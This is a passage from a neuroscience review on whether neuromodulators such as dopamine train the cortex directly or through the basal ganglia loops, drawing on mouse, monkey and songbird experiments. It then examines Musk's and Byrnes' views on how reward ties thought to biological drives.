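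Acetylcholine in V1 does well by the standards set for dopamine. It arrives in quantity, its timing determines what the neurons learn, and they don't learn without it. It is less clear whether it carries a reward prediction error. Hegedüs, Sviatkó and colleagues (2022), in *Cholinergic activity reflects reward expectations and predicts behavioral responses*, found that acetylcholine neurons responded more to surprising rewards than to expected ones, as an error signal should. But their activity also rose in response to punishments, where a reward prediction error would fall. The signal may mark when something important happened better than it marks whether the event was good or bad.

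### Noradrenaline as a measure of surprise

Noradrenaline reaches the cortex from the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem. Jordan and Keller recorded from its axons in the cortex of 13 mice that ran through a virtual tunnel. When the walls suddenly stopped moving while a mouse ran, the axons became more active, and more so the faster it was running. They also responded when the walls began to move while the mouse stood still. Their activity followed the size of the mismatch:

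error = |running speed − speed of the walls|

If a mouse runs at 20 centimeters per second and the walls stop moving, the error is 20 centimeters per second. The error is the same size if the mouse stands still and the walls move at that speed. The visual cortex predicted too much movement in the first case and too little in the second, so it should correct its predictions in opposite directions, but the noradrenaline signal is the same. The axons carrying this signal responded alike in motor and visual areas, which is consistent with a broadcast signal.

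Such a signal can set how much the cortex learns, but not what it learns. If noradrenaline doubled the learning rate in the self-supervised rule, every correction would double in size and keep its direction.

To test for an effect on learning, Jordan and Keller activated the axons for a second at a time, about every seven seconds, while mice ran through the tunnel. Within 5 to 10 minutes, neurons in V1 responded less to moving walls during running, resembling the effect of growing up with the tunnel. This happened only for the direction of movement that mice see when they run forward, and only if the walls had moved in step with the running during the stimulation. Six mice that strongly expressed the light-sensitive protein showed the effect, while six that expressed it weakly and seven that lacked it did not. Mice that learn without reward may therefore still depend on a chemical signal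 from the brainstem when they meet something unexpected. Jordan and Keller cite evidence that novelty also activates the locus coeruleus, so the unrewarded mice in the corridors could have had such a signal.

Noradrenaline may also matter when a reward is worse than expected. *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning* reports that the locus coeruleus is important when animals learn from such disappointments to respond less. This might compensate for the lack of a clear dip in prefrontal dopamine after disappointments, although the experiment doesn't show that the noradrenaline acted in the cortex. Serotonin could be involved in prediction as well. *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex* reports that these axons also change their activity with how closely movement and vision have recently been linked.

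### Eligibility traces in the cortex

These signals can credit earlier activity only if cortical synapses keep a trace of it. He, Huertas and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, found two kinds of trace in brain slices. They stimulated one input to a neuron 10 milliseconds before making the neuron fire a burst, and another input 10 milliseconds after the burst. The first order usually favors strengthening and the second weakening, but in these slices neither changed the synapses by itself. Immediately after 200 such pairings, they puffed a chemical onto the tissue for ten seconds.

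| Chemical applied after the pairings | Visual cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Noradrenaline | Strengthens the first input | Strengthens the first input |
| Serotonin | Weakens the second input | Weakens the second input |
| Dopamine | No effect | Strengthens the first input |
| Carbachol (imitates acetylcholine) | No effect | No effect |

In the visual cortex, the brain's own noradrenaline and serotonin had the same effects when the researchers used light to release them after the pairings, but not before. The trace for strengthening was about half gone after five seconds and completely gone after ten. The trace for weakening was gone within five. *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces* (Hong, Mesik and colleagues, 2022) reports that noradrenaline also raises the visual cortex's responses, and serotonin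 lowers them, by acting on these traces.

Because the traces fade at different speeds, a signal that always has the same sign could either strengthen or weaken synapses. He and colleagues used this idea in a model of reward timing, in which the change in a synapse equals its strengthening trace minus its weakening trace at the moment of reward. Suppose that while a group of connected neurons is active, the strengthening trace is 1.0 and the weakening trace is 1.2. When the activity stops, the strengthening trace halves every two seconds and the weakening trace halves every second.

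| When reward comes | Strengthening trace | Weakening trace | Change in the connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the neurons are still active | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| Half a second after they stop | 0.84 | 0.85 | About 0 |
| Two seconds after they stop | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |

If the activity stops too early, the connections between the neurons strengthen and the activity lasts longer next time. If it continues too long, the connections weaken. The activity eventually lasts almost until the reward, even though the reward signal never turns negative. Neurons can therefore learn an interval from a signal that marks only when the reward arrives.

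The model doesn't explain how acetylcholine does this in V1, because carbachol converted neither trace. Carbachol did promote synaptic weakening when He and colleagues applied it for a long time before the pairings. Acetylcholine might prepare synapses for change, or act on neurons in other layers.

In the prefrontal cortex, a later dose of dopamine can strengthen synapses that were active earlier, which supports the case for direct teaching there. But the pipette held dopamine at 50 micromolar, roughly 2,000 times the average background level in Spühler and Hauri's simulation. The experiment also showed only strengthening, and did not test whether a dip in dopamine would weaken synapses. The same dose had no effect in the visual cortex, so the two regions differ in how their synapses respond to dopamine as well as in how much they receive. Researchers would have to repeat the virtual-corridor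 experiment in the frontal cortex, with and without dopamine there, before extending its result to the cortex as a whole.

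## Whether the basal ganglia pass their learning on to the cortex

In two-stage models, the striatum learns from reward and then trains the cortex. If so, neurons in the striatum should change before neurons in the cortex, and silencing the basal ganglia's output should undo something an animal has just learned but have little effect on an old skill, which the cortex would by then produce without help. Recordings in monkeys give mixed support for the first prediction. The best tests of the second come from songbirds.

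### Which changes first

Pasupathy and Miller (2005), in *Different time courses of learning-related activity in the prefrontal cortex and striatum*, recorded simultaneously from the prefrontal cortex and the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, in two monkeys. Each day, a monkey saw two new pictures and learned by trial and error which one meant "look left" and which meant "look right." A picture appeared for half a second, the monkey waited another second, and a correct eye movement earned juice. Once the monkey chose correctly at least 90% of the time, the researchers swapped the two meanings without warning, and it had to learn them again. Over 51 sessions, they recorded from 432 prefrontal neurons and 279 caudate neurons.

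More than a third of the neurons in each structure fired differently for left and right eye movements. Just after a swap, this difference appeared only around the time the eyes moved. As the monkey learned, the difference appeared earlier in the trial, until the firing predicted the monkey's choice about a second in advance. The table shows how many correct trials with each picture this shift took.

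| | Fastest change | Change complete |
|---|---|---|
| Caudate nucleus | Trial 4 | Trial 6 |
| Prefrontal cortex | Trial 7 | Trial 12 |
| The monkeys' choices and reaction times | – | About trial 20 |

The trial numbers are approximate because the researchers calculated each value over a window of eight trials. But they did this the same way for both structures, so the averaging doesn't explain why the caudate led.

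The order fits a striatum that trains the cortex, but it would look the same if the two structures learned independently from the same rewards at different speeds. Pasupathy and Miller suggest another possibility, that the two competed. The caudate may have formed a new habit quickly after each swap, while a slower but more flexible prefrontal cortex controlled what the monkey did. The monkeys' accuracy followed the prefrontal change more closely than the caudate change (the correlations were 0.96 and 0.79 in size), but this could also happen if the striatum had trained the cortex.

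In other recordings, neither the basal ganglia nor the cortex consistently led. *The basal ganglia* (Graybiel, 2005) describes an experiment by Brasted and Wise in which monkeys learned which movement went with which cue. Neurons in the premotor cortex and the putamen changed at about the same rate, and so did the monkeys' behavior. In another experiment that Graybiel reviews, activity in the striatum came before, after or at the same time as activity in the prefrontal cortex, depending on the part of the task. However, those monkeys already knew the task well, so the result is only weak evidence about which structure learns first.

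Graybiel also suggests that the swaps may have caused the early firing in the caudate. Later work from Miller's laboratory makes this more plausible. In *Rapid Association Learning in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Cromer, Machon and Miller (2010) report that the prefrontal cortex learns associations rapidly when they never reverse.

The order even changed within one experiment, in which monkeys learned each day to sort new patterns of dots into two categories, looking left for one and right for the other. At first there were few patterns, so the monkeys could memorize the response to each, and activity in the striatum predicted their choices earlier than activity in the prefrontal cortex did. As the number of patterns grew and the monkeys had to learn the categories, activity in the prefrontal cortex began to predict their choices first. The striatum may therefore lead when an animal links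 one sight to one response, and the cortex may lead when the animal has to work out what many sights have in common. If the cortex does lead then, it can't simply be copying what the striatum has learned.

### Silencing the output in songbirds

In songbirds, the route through the basal ganglia ends at LMAN, which sends axons to RA, the area that controls the vocal muscles. *Neural mechanisms of hierarchically distinct forms of vocal learning in adult songbirds* (Warren, 2012) reports that silencing LMAN in a young bird abruptly fixes its song in an abnormally simple form and stops further learning. When LMAN is silenced in an adult, the song keeps its structure and only becomes less variable.

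This difference between young and adult birds has a simple explanation that involves no transfer of learning. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) found that silencing LMAN removed much of the variation in young birds' songs. A bird that sings the same thing every time has nothing to select from, so it can't learn by trial and error. To find out whether LMAN also carries what a bird has learned, researchers had to teach a bird something specific and then silence LMAN.

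Andalman and Fee (2009), in *A basal ganglia-forebrain circuit in the songbird biases motor output*, taught five zebra finches to change the pitch of one syllable. An implanted speaker played a burst of noise whenever the bird sang the syllable above a certain pitch, and within hours the bird sang it lower. The researchers could also raise the pitch by playing the noise when it was too low. Each morning they moved the threshold to the pitch the bird had reached the day before, so the pitch kept shifting by about 15 hertz a day.

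On alternate days, after about four hours of singing, they silenced LMAN with a drug. The pitch immediately moved back by an average of 16 hertz, about as much as the bird had learned that morning, but changes from earlier days remained. Fluid without the drug did not move the pitch back. The table shows the pattern for a bird that starts at 600 hertz and learns exactly 15 hertz a day.

| Day | Pitch in the morning | Pitch after practice | Pitch with LMAN silenced | Change that depends on LMAN | Change that no longer does |
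|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 615 | 600 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 615 | 630 | 615 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 630 | 645 | 630 | 15 | 30 |

LMAN's contribution stayed the same size while the total change grew. Each day's correction first depended on LMAN, but by the next day the direct pathway from HVC to RA could produce it alone. On days when LMAN contributed more, the direct pathway also changed more by the following day. LMAN's contribution accounted for 70% of the variation in that change, but for only 18% of the variation in the change on the same day. LMAN's output therefore probably trains the direct pathway, although Andalman and Fee accept that two separate mechanisms could have produced matching changes.

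Because the target pitch moved every day, the experiment couldn't directly measure how long the transfer takes. Warren and colleagues measured it in Bengalese finches, in work first published in 2011. They shifted the pitch of a syllable over a few days, then held the shift constant and silenced LMAN every day or two.

| Days at the new pitch | Share of the learned change lost when LMAN was silent |
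|---|---|
| 1–2 | 45% |
| 3–4 | 27% |
| 5–6 | 15% (not reliably different from zero) |

Silencing LMAN reduced the song's variability by about the same amount throughout, so the drug was still working. In these birds, the transfer took most of a week rather than a night.

Warren also tested how the correction reaches RA. LMAN signals to RA mostly through one kind of glutamate receptor, which the direct pathway relies on less. Blocking those receptors in RA undid 46% of the recent learning, almost exactly as much as silencing LMAN did. The correction therefore seems to arrive as ordinary excitation that changes how RA's neurons fire, which is how the basal ganglia influence the cortex in two-stage models.

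In *Dynamic top-down biasing implements rapid adaptive changes to individual movements*, disrupting LMAN with brief electrical pulses in a narrow window before the syllable was enough to remove the correction. This is evidence against the possibility that LMAN plays only a permissive role, in which the direct pathway already holds the correction but needs some input from LMAN to express it. A general enabling signal would be less likely to depend on such exact timing.

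A harder problem is that LMAN is itself comparable to cortex. Silencing LMAN shows that the correction passes through it, but the learning could have taken place there, in Area X, or in both. Andalman and Fee think Area X evaluates the variations LMAN produces and favors the better ones, but their experiment didn't test this.

The circuit also supports learning from signals that a bird doesn't hear. In *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain*, birds learned to change their pitch in response to skin stimulation, but six birds tested after LMAN lesions didn't reliably learn this way. But some learning from the same kinds of penalty doesn't need LMAN. Warren used noise to teach Bengalese finches to change the order of their syllables, and LMAN lesions didn't affect this learning, though they prevented changes in pitch.

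The transfer also doesn't make a change permanent. When Warren switched off the noise after one to two weeks, the birds returned most of the way to their original pitch within three days. Silencing LMAN during this return pushed the pitch back towards the value they had learned under the noise. Evidently LMAN carries the most recent correction, whichever way the pitch is moving, and some other part of the brain still stores the original song as a target.

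### The thalamus and the mouse motor cortex

In mammals, signals from the basal ganglia reach the cortex through the thalamus. Ramot and colleagues studied the step from thalamus to cortex while mice spent two weeks learning to press a lever after a tone to get water. They recorded from axons that reach the upper layers of M1 from its four main outside sources of input: the motor thalamus, the neighboring touch cortex, the secondary motor cortex and M1 on the other side of the brain. In trained mice, activity in the thalamic axons best indicated whether the animal was making a rewarded press. These were also the only axons that, on average, became active before the movement began.

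Ramot and colleagues then used light to activate the thalamic axons within M1. The share of neurons in layers 2 and 3 that responded strongly was about 9% both before and after training, but only about half of them were the same neurons. Forty-seven responded strongly both times, 51 only before training and 49 only afterwards.

The 49 neurons that began responding to the thalamus had carried the most information about the movement from the start, and the 51 that stopped responding had carried the least. Because those 49 neurons were linked to the movement before the thalamus could strongly drive them, the thalamus didn't create that link, though it may have strengthened it later. Neurons that responded to the thalamus throughout also came to carry more information about the press, as expected if thalamic activity trains the cortex.

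When the researchers silenced the motor thalamus in trained mice, the animals earned fewer rewards and took longer to earn them. Silencing only the thalamic axons in M1 had a similar effect, though this test used just six mice and three controls. On the third day of training, silencing the thalamus made no detectable difference. In the finches, by contrast, a correction depended on LMAN at first but later did not.

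The simplest two-stage model predicts that the mice would show the same pattern as the finches. Two weeks may have been too short for M1 to start working independently, or the silencing may have been too weak to affect beginners, as Ramot and colleagues acknowledge. Or perhaps a mouse's motor cortex never takes over the whole skill and continues to need the thalamus to start each movement.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the basal ganglia, because the motor thalamus also relays signals from the cerebellum. Caligiore and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia may quickly find a rough way to adapt a movement, which the cerebellum then refines. Either contribution could have changed what the thalamus sent to M1. The recordings also mixed inputs from several thalamic nuclei. To tell the two contributions apart, researchers would have to silence the axons from the basal ganglia and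 those from the cerebellum separately as mice learn.

### Where the cortex meets the striatum

Researchers have also watched the start of the loop change as mice learn. Sheng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Remodelling of corticostriatal axonal boutons during motor learning*, followed thousands of boutons (the swellings where axons form synapses) on M1 axons in the striatum. Mice earned water by pushing a lever after a cue. Pushing it at other times earned nothing and delayed the next cue.

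Over about two weeks of training, the share of boutons active only during rewarded pushes rose, while the share active only during unrewarded pushes fell. Nearly half of the boutons that at first responded only to unrewarded pushes stopped responding to either kind, and another 20% switched to rewarded pushes. The axons also grew new boutons. These were more likely to respond to rewarded pushes, and they tended to survive, while boutons that responded to unrewarded pushes tended to disappear.

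These changes happened on the cortical side of the synapse, in the parts of cortical neurons that extend outside the cortex. Boutons on the same axon didn't always act together. Early in training, about 35% of the bursts of activity in a pair of boutons appeared in only one of them, compared with about 20% later. A neuron in M1 might therefore change its effect on the striatum without changing its connections to other cortical neurons. If dopamine guides such changes, it could do so in the striatum, where it is plentiful.

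It isn't clear how much reward itself contributed, because rewarded pushes also followed a cue and unrewarded ones didn't. When Sheng and colleagues delayed the water, only about 27% of the boutons that responded to rewarded pushes shifted their activity to the later time, so most of these boutons seem to reflect the movement rather than the reward. The boutons also carry signals away from the cortex, so their changes can't show whether the striatum sends anything useful back.

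### Skills that outlast the basal ganglia's output

If the cortex takes over a skill, an animal should still be able to perform it without output from the basal ganglia. In 2010, Michel Desmurget and Robert Turner tested this in monkeys that had thoroughly practiced sequences of reaching movements. They temporarily silenced the internal globus pallidus, one of the basal ganglia's output nuclei. The monkeys moved more slowly and their reaches fell short, but they could still perform the learned sequences.

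Adult songbirds show the same independence. *Contributions of an avian basal ganglia-forebrain circuit to real-time modulation of song* describes the circuit through LMAN as necessary for learning a song and for changing it later, but not for singing it. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced inhibitory neurons in HVC, which degraded adult zebra finches' songs. The songs later recovered, and the recovery didn't require LMAN.

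The monkeys' result fits two-stage learning, but the cortex could also have learned the sequences by itself from the beginning. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would also have to silence the same output early in training and test whether it was necessary then. The pitch experiments in finches measured a change from dependence to independence, so they are better evidence for a transfer.

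Skills don't always end up in the cortex, however. Ramot and colleagues cite experiments in which months of training made some movements independent of M1. They also cite a study by Kawai and colleagues in which animals needed motor cortex to learn a skill but not to perform it. Murray and Escola's arrangement, with fast learning in the cortex and slower learning below it, fits such skills better.

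### How the two routes could work together

The strictest version of the two-stage model also doesn't easily explain why rats that lost dopamine axons in M1 improved much less than normal at reaching. Their striatum kept its own dopamine, so it should have continued to favor successful reaches, and Hebbian synapses in M1 should have learned from them. The loop therefore doesn't seem to be enough for this skill without dopamine in the cortex.

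One way to combine the two routes is to let the loop influence which cortical neurons are active, while dopamine in the cortex determines how readily their synapses change. The rule for a synapse in M1 would then be

Δw = η × D × x × y

where x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, η is a learning rate, and D is 1 when M1 has its normal dopamine supply and 0 when it has none. D is permissive, because it doesn't depend on whether the last reach succeeded.

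Suppose a rat makes 100 attempts to grasp a pellet, and each attempt strengthens the synapses for the grip used by 0.01 × D. If the rat's striatum has learned that a firm grip works better, the loop leads the rat to use a firm grip 75 times and a loose grip 25 times. Without that learning, the rat uses each grip 50 times.

| Has the striatum learned? | D in M1 | Synapses for the firm grip | Synapses for the loose grip |
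|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Yes | 0.4 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

Losing part of the dopamine supply to M1 slows learning there, and losing all of it stops learning, even though the striatum has learned which grip is better. Synapses that have already changed keep their strength, which would explain why rats kept a skill they had mastered before losing the dopamine axons. A steady supply of levodopa could help because it would raise D while the loop continued to favor the better grip.

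The last row suggests a test of whether dopamine in M1 also teaches. Researchers could prevent the striatum from learning while leaving M1's dopamine intact. If dopamine in M1 is only permissive, and M1 has no other source of information about success, the synapses for both grips should strengthen equally. If it teaches, the synapses for the firm grip should strengthen more.

This combination does not explain why rats without dopamine in M1 failed to improve. In two-stage models, the loop can control behavior by itself at first, so the rats should still have improved by relying on the striatum. Perhaps the loop can only choose among movements that M1 can already produce. A rat reaching through a narrow window for a pellet may have to combine paw and finger movements in a new way, which would require changes within M1 from the start. Choosing between two familiar responses, such as looking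 left or right, would not require such changes, so an animal might learn to do that through the loop even without dopamine in the cortex.

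## Whether reward ties thought to biological drives

The dispute over which brain areas dopamine teaches bears on a broader idea, that human thinking ultimately serves biological drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Elon Musk, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, has given a well-known recent version of this idea. In a 2018 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Musk said that "the cortex is mostly in service to the limbic system," a group of structures beneath the cortex that he described as the primitive brain. Musk argued that most of the computing power of the reasoning part of the brain goes into making the limbic system happy, though people may think that the reasoning part is in charge.

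Musk wants to add a third layer to the limbic system and cortex. Tim Urban described the plan in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), after interviewing Musk and the company's staff. Musk calls the addition a "digital tertiary layer." Urban says this can mean an implant that joins the limbic system and cortex as a new part of the brain. It can also mean an AI system that communicates through the implant, whose output a person would experience as their own thinking. Musk told Urban that this AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, and that an AI so closely joined to people would be less likely to turn on them. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, which reports on another interview, Musk says that phones, computers and watches already form such a layer.

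Musk later added qualifications. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he suggested that humans could remain useful to a superintelligent AI as a "source of will." The limbic system would want something, the cortex would work out how to get it, and computers would help. When Fridman objected that people also want to relieve suffering, Musk agreed that some do, and added that people have "higher level goals" such as understanding the universe. He also used the phrase "cortical override to a limbic instinct" for a habit of removing more parts from a design than feels comfortable, so he doesn't think the cortex always does what the limbic system wants.

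### Layers, or learning and steering

Musk and Urban draw on a model of the brain that the neurologist Paul MacLean popularized in the 1960s and 1970s. In this model, the brain evolved in three layers: a reptilian core, a limbic system that arrived with early mammals, and a neocortex on top. This evolutionary account is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers, including the tissue that became the neocortex in mammals.

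The limbic system is also a group of structures with different functions, not a single system for drives. Urban's description of it covers the amygdala, hippocampus and thalamus, but the hippocampus helps animals remember places and events, and the thalamus passes signals to and from the cortex. Urban puts the midbrain, which contains most dopamine neurons, in the reptilian layer. Musk's claim makes more sense if "limbic system" means the circuits that register the body's needs and turn them into reward. Many of these circuits are in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

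Steven Byrnes has a more careful version of the idea. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain and starts life with almost no knowledge. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely determine its wiring, and it supplies reward and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

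In this model, a thought of buying bread goes through four steps:

1. The cortex produces the thought, using what it has learned about the world.
2. Other learned circuits, including some in the striatum and amygdala, predict what the thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste within minutes.
3. The steering circuits combine these predictions with their own information about the body, such as low energy, and judge the thought good or bad overall.
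4. A good thought stays active and can lead to action. A bad one fades, and the cortex produces another.

The steering circuits respond to a simple prediction that food is coming, without representing bread or shops. Byrnes therefore compares the two subsystems to interlocking gears in one machine and rejects the idea of a clever servant working for a primitive master. Byrnes presents the model as a personal synthesis, not a consensus among neuroscientists.

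### Three kinds of tie

Reward could tie thought to drives in at least three ways:

- **Shaping knowledge.** Reward changes what the cortex represents.
- **Selecting.** Reward determines which of the available thoughts and actions go ahead.
- **Setting values.** Reward determines which outcomes count as good.

People can learn something without a biological drive and later use it to satisfy one. For example, a woman who moves to a new town might explore it one morning after a large breakfast, walking past a bakery and a library without wanting anything from either. A month later, she might come home hungry to an empty fridge and walk to the bakery by a route she has never taken before. Hunger now determines how she uses her map of the streets, but she learned it without hunger or food, much as rats learn a maze before they find food in it.

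A simple formula can represent how much each trip is worth to her:

worth = hunger × food + curiosity × interest − 0.2 × minutes of walking

After breakfast, her hunger is 0.1 and her curiosity is 0.8. When she comes home a month later, they are 0.9 and 0.3.

| Place | Minutes away | Food | Interest | Worth after breakfast | Worth when hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 7 |
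| Library | 5 | 0 | 6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Her map, which consists of the distances and what each place contains, is the same on both occasions. Only her drives have changed, and that changes which destination is better.

The simple temporal-difference rule can't make this switch, because it stores one value for the bakery, based on past rewards, and has no term for hunger. Yet even rats can revalue something before they have any new experience of it. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported that rats learned to turn away from a lever whose appearance signaled a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the salty water unpleasant. Their new need had made salt desirable, and they already knew that the lever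 signaled it.

### What depends on where dopamine teaches

The three views of dopamine have different implications for knowledge, but much the same implications for selection and values.

| Kind of tie | Dopamine trains the cortex directly | Dopamine acts only through the loops | Both are partly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping knowledge | Strong wherever enough dopamine arrives | Indirect, through what the person does and which cortical neurons the loops activate | Stronger for plans and skills than for sights and sounds |
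| Selecting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Setting values | Yes, but something else must decide what counts as a reward | The same | The same |

If dopamine trains the cortex directly, enjoying the bakery's bread could change the woman's map itself. Her cortex might come to distinguish the streets around the bakery more finely than other streets she has walked just as often. If dopamine acts only through the loops, reward would mostly affect her map by changing where she goes. She would know the bakery's streets better because she walks them more, and would know the library's streets equally well if she walked them as often.

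The evidence fits a mixture, with some cortical learning depending on reward signals and some not. Mice can learn to distinguish pictures without a water reward, while rats need dopamine in the motor cortex to learn a new reach normally. But if dopamine in the motor cortex only allows learning to happen, without determining what is learned, then even a cortical area that needs dopamine could learn mostly from other signals.

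The claim about selection holds on all three views because each accepts that dopamine trains the striatum, which influences what the frontal cortex does next. The claim about values also holds, but dopamine can't be the only source of values. Before dopamine neurons can signal a prediction error, other circuits must treat bread as rewarding and a burned hand as punishing. Those circuits don't have to concern bodily needs. Costa and colleagues found that striatal dopamine also responds to errors in predicting neutral events, so a brain could learn from dopamine about things unrelated to food, water or pain.

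The best-supported part of Musk's claim is that reward and bodily needs influence which thoughts lead to action. This is true whether or not dopamine changes any synapses in the cortex. Much less evidence supports the idea that *most* of what the cortex does serves drives. Nobody has measured what share of its activity does so, and much of the cortex's activity may go into predicting sights and sounds that never affect reward.

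### Knowing the way but not setting out

If reward mainly selects among thoughts, a person or animal that loses dopamine or has basal ganglia damage should still have knowledge but not use it. Some of the evidence comes from mice that can't make dopamine, which Zhou and Palmiter created by deleting the gene for the enzyme tyrosine hydroxylase (*Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, 2012). The mice seem normal at birth, but they gradually move and eat less and die at about three weeks of age.

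Levodopa keeps dopamine-deficient mice alive. Raising dopamine in the striatum to 10% of the normal level is enough for them to feed normally. Palmiter's laboratory later restored feeding by using gene therapy to restore dopamine production in the caudate and putamen alone, so a mouse can feed itself without restored dopamine in the cortex. *Peptide YY Causes Apathy-Like Behavior via the Dopamine D2 Receptor* (2018) cites evidence that dopamine-deficient mice also build fewer nests, and that levodopa reverses this.

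The mice still seem able to tell good food from bad. *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease* (2014) reports that they strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. The paper distinguishes "liking" a food, which doesn't require dopamine, from "wanting" it enough to pursue it, which does.

That distinction may be too simple for feeding. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* (2017), researchers observed the mice for the first six hours of the night, 24 and 72 hours after their last dose of levodopa. The mice approached their food about as often as normal mice and spent about as long eating, but they ate less. The researchers concluded that the mice were still motivated to eat. They gave the mice a soft gel because dopamine-deficient mice have trouble with hard pellets. So these mice may starve partly because they eat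 inefficiently, not only because they fail to start eating.

A maze experiment published in 2005 by Siobhan Robinson, Palmiter and colleagues separates knowledge from action more clearly. Dopamine-deficient mice normally move too little to run a maze, so the researchers gave some of them caffeine, which made them active without restoring their dopamine. These mice ran through a T-shaped maze with food in one arm but didn't reliably go for the food. When the researchers later gave them levodopa, the mice chose the correct arm, which showed that they had learned where the food was without dopamine but needed it to act on that knowledge. This is a problem for any theory in which all learning about rewards depends on dopamine, whether in the cortex or the striatum.

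The closest human parallel is auto-activation deficit, which the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described in the 1980s. It can follow damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, for example from carbon monoxide poisoning or a lack of oxygen. Patients may sit for hours doing nothing without feeling bored, and some say their minds are blank. But when someone asks them a question or gives them a task, they can often answer sensibly, solve problems and move normally. A patient with the woman's map could direct a visitor to the bakery but still sit at home hungry instead of going there.

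In 2008, Liane Schmidt, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues had such patients squeeze a handgrip. The patients could squeeze harder or more gently when told to, but when a stronger squeeze earned more money, they didn't adjust their effort to the sum at stake as other people did. Their skin still reacted to larger sums, so they seem to have registered that more money was better but had difficulty turning that value into effort.

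These patients are good evidence that selection can fail while much of a person's knowledge survives. They are weaker evidence about dopamine, because their injuries destroy tissue in the basal ganglia rather than removing only dopamine. Their condition also can't show how they acquired their knowledge, since most had healthy basal ganglia for decades before their injuries.

### Drives that reach the cortex by other routes

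Hunger acts partly through dopamine. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus become more active when the body is short of energy. *Metabolic sensing in AgRP neurons integrates homeostatic state with dopamine signalling* (2022) describes mice whose AgRP neurons sensed the body's energy poorly. These mice released less dopamine in parts of the striatum in response to food. When well fed, they learned to earn food as well as normal mice did, but when they were later fasted, they worked less hard for sugar than normal mice. Hunger therefore affects how much dopamine food releases, which could affect both what an animal learns and how hard it works.

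But hunger can also influence the cortex by a route that bypasses the midbrain dopamine neurons. Yoav Livneh, Mark Andermann and colleagues (2017) recorded from the insular cortex, a region that receives signals about taste and the inside of the body, while mice looked at pictures, one of which meant that food was available. Neurons there responded to the food picture when the mice were hungry, but much less when they were full. Activating AgRP neurons in full mice brought back much of the response. The researchers traced a route from the hypothalamus through the thalamus and amygdala to the insular cortex. Dopamine could still affect transmission along this route, but it doesn't have to carry the hunger signal.

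A second study by the group, in 2020, found that background activity in the insular cortex had one pattern when mice were short of food or water and gradually changed to another as they ate or drank. When a hungry mouse saw a sign of food, the activity briefly shifted towards the pattern for being full, as if the cortex were predicting how the body would feel after the meal. Full mice with artificially activated AgRP neurons went looking for food, but their insular cortex still showed the pattern for being full. Part of the cortex can therefore represent the body's needs accurately while other circuits make the animal act on a need it doesn't have.

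These results matter because a cortex that learned entirely by prediction could still have strong links to drives. It would learn to predict hunger, among other things, and hunger would change which sights caught the animal's attention. The bakery sign might produce a stronger response in the woman's insular cortex because she is hungry, even if no burst of dopamine had ever changed a synapse there.

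### Acting against a drive

People also do things that no obvious biological drive explains. The woman might walk past the bakery because she is on hunger strike to free a prisoner she has never met. Other people spend years on a proof that will earn them nothing.

One reply is that people learn such aims, which first gained their value from reward. A child whose parents praise her for fairness may come to value fairness itself, just as the light before the juice gains value in the temporal-difference rule. But in its simplest form, the rule also predicts that this value will fade when the rewards stop. With a learning rate of 0.1, a value of 1 would fall to about 0.12 after 20 occasions without reward, yet some people keep to a principle through far more unrewarded occasions than that.

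Byrnes suggests that innate social drives keep supplying the reward. A hunger striker can imagine how she looks to people she admires, and that thought feels good long before anyone leaves prison. On this view, her hunger and her wish for justice both depend on innate drives, but those drives conflict. Byrnes adds that the striker could use prediction alone to work out what will happen if she eats or refuses food, but not which outcome to prefer. Something has to feel good or bad in its own right, and Byrnes thinks that feeling always comes from the steering circuits.

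The argument that reward ties thought to biological drives is plausible, but it could explain any behavior by inventing another drive, so it needs independent evidence that the drives exist. Researchers have found some such evidence in rodents, where groups of neurons in the hypothalamus control parental care and sociability. No one has found a comparable circuit for a commitment to justice. Some motives, such as curiosity, may arise partly from how the cortex itself learns.

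Even if every aim began with reward, some might no longer serve a biological drive. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that a motive can persist after its original purpose is gone, as when a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea after retiring. Brain circuits may allow something similar, since a finch's learned change in pitch eventually stops depending on the basal ganglia. If habits of thought can become independent in the same way, reward could have started a pattern of thinking that no longer depends on it. This is speculative, because the finch experiments tested song rather than values.

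### Adding a third layer

Musk argues for a third layer on the assumption that a fast enough connection would put AI in the position the cortex now occupies. But the cortex's tie to drives normally depends on how the receiving circuits use certain signals, not on speed. These signals can be quite simple, such as a burst of dopamine or a sign that the body is short of energy. A patient with auto-activation deficit may have most of the cortex's fast internal connections intact, yet do almost nothing without prompting.

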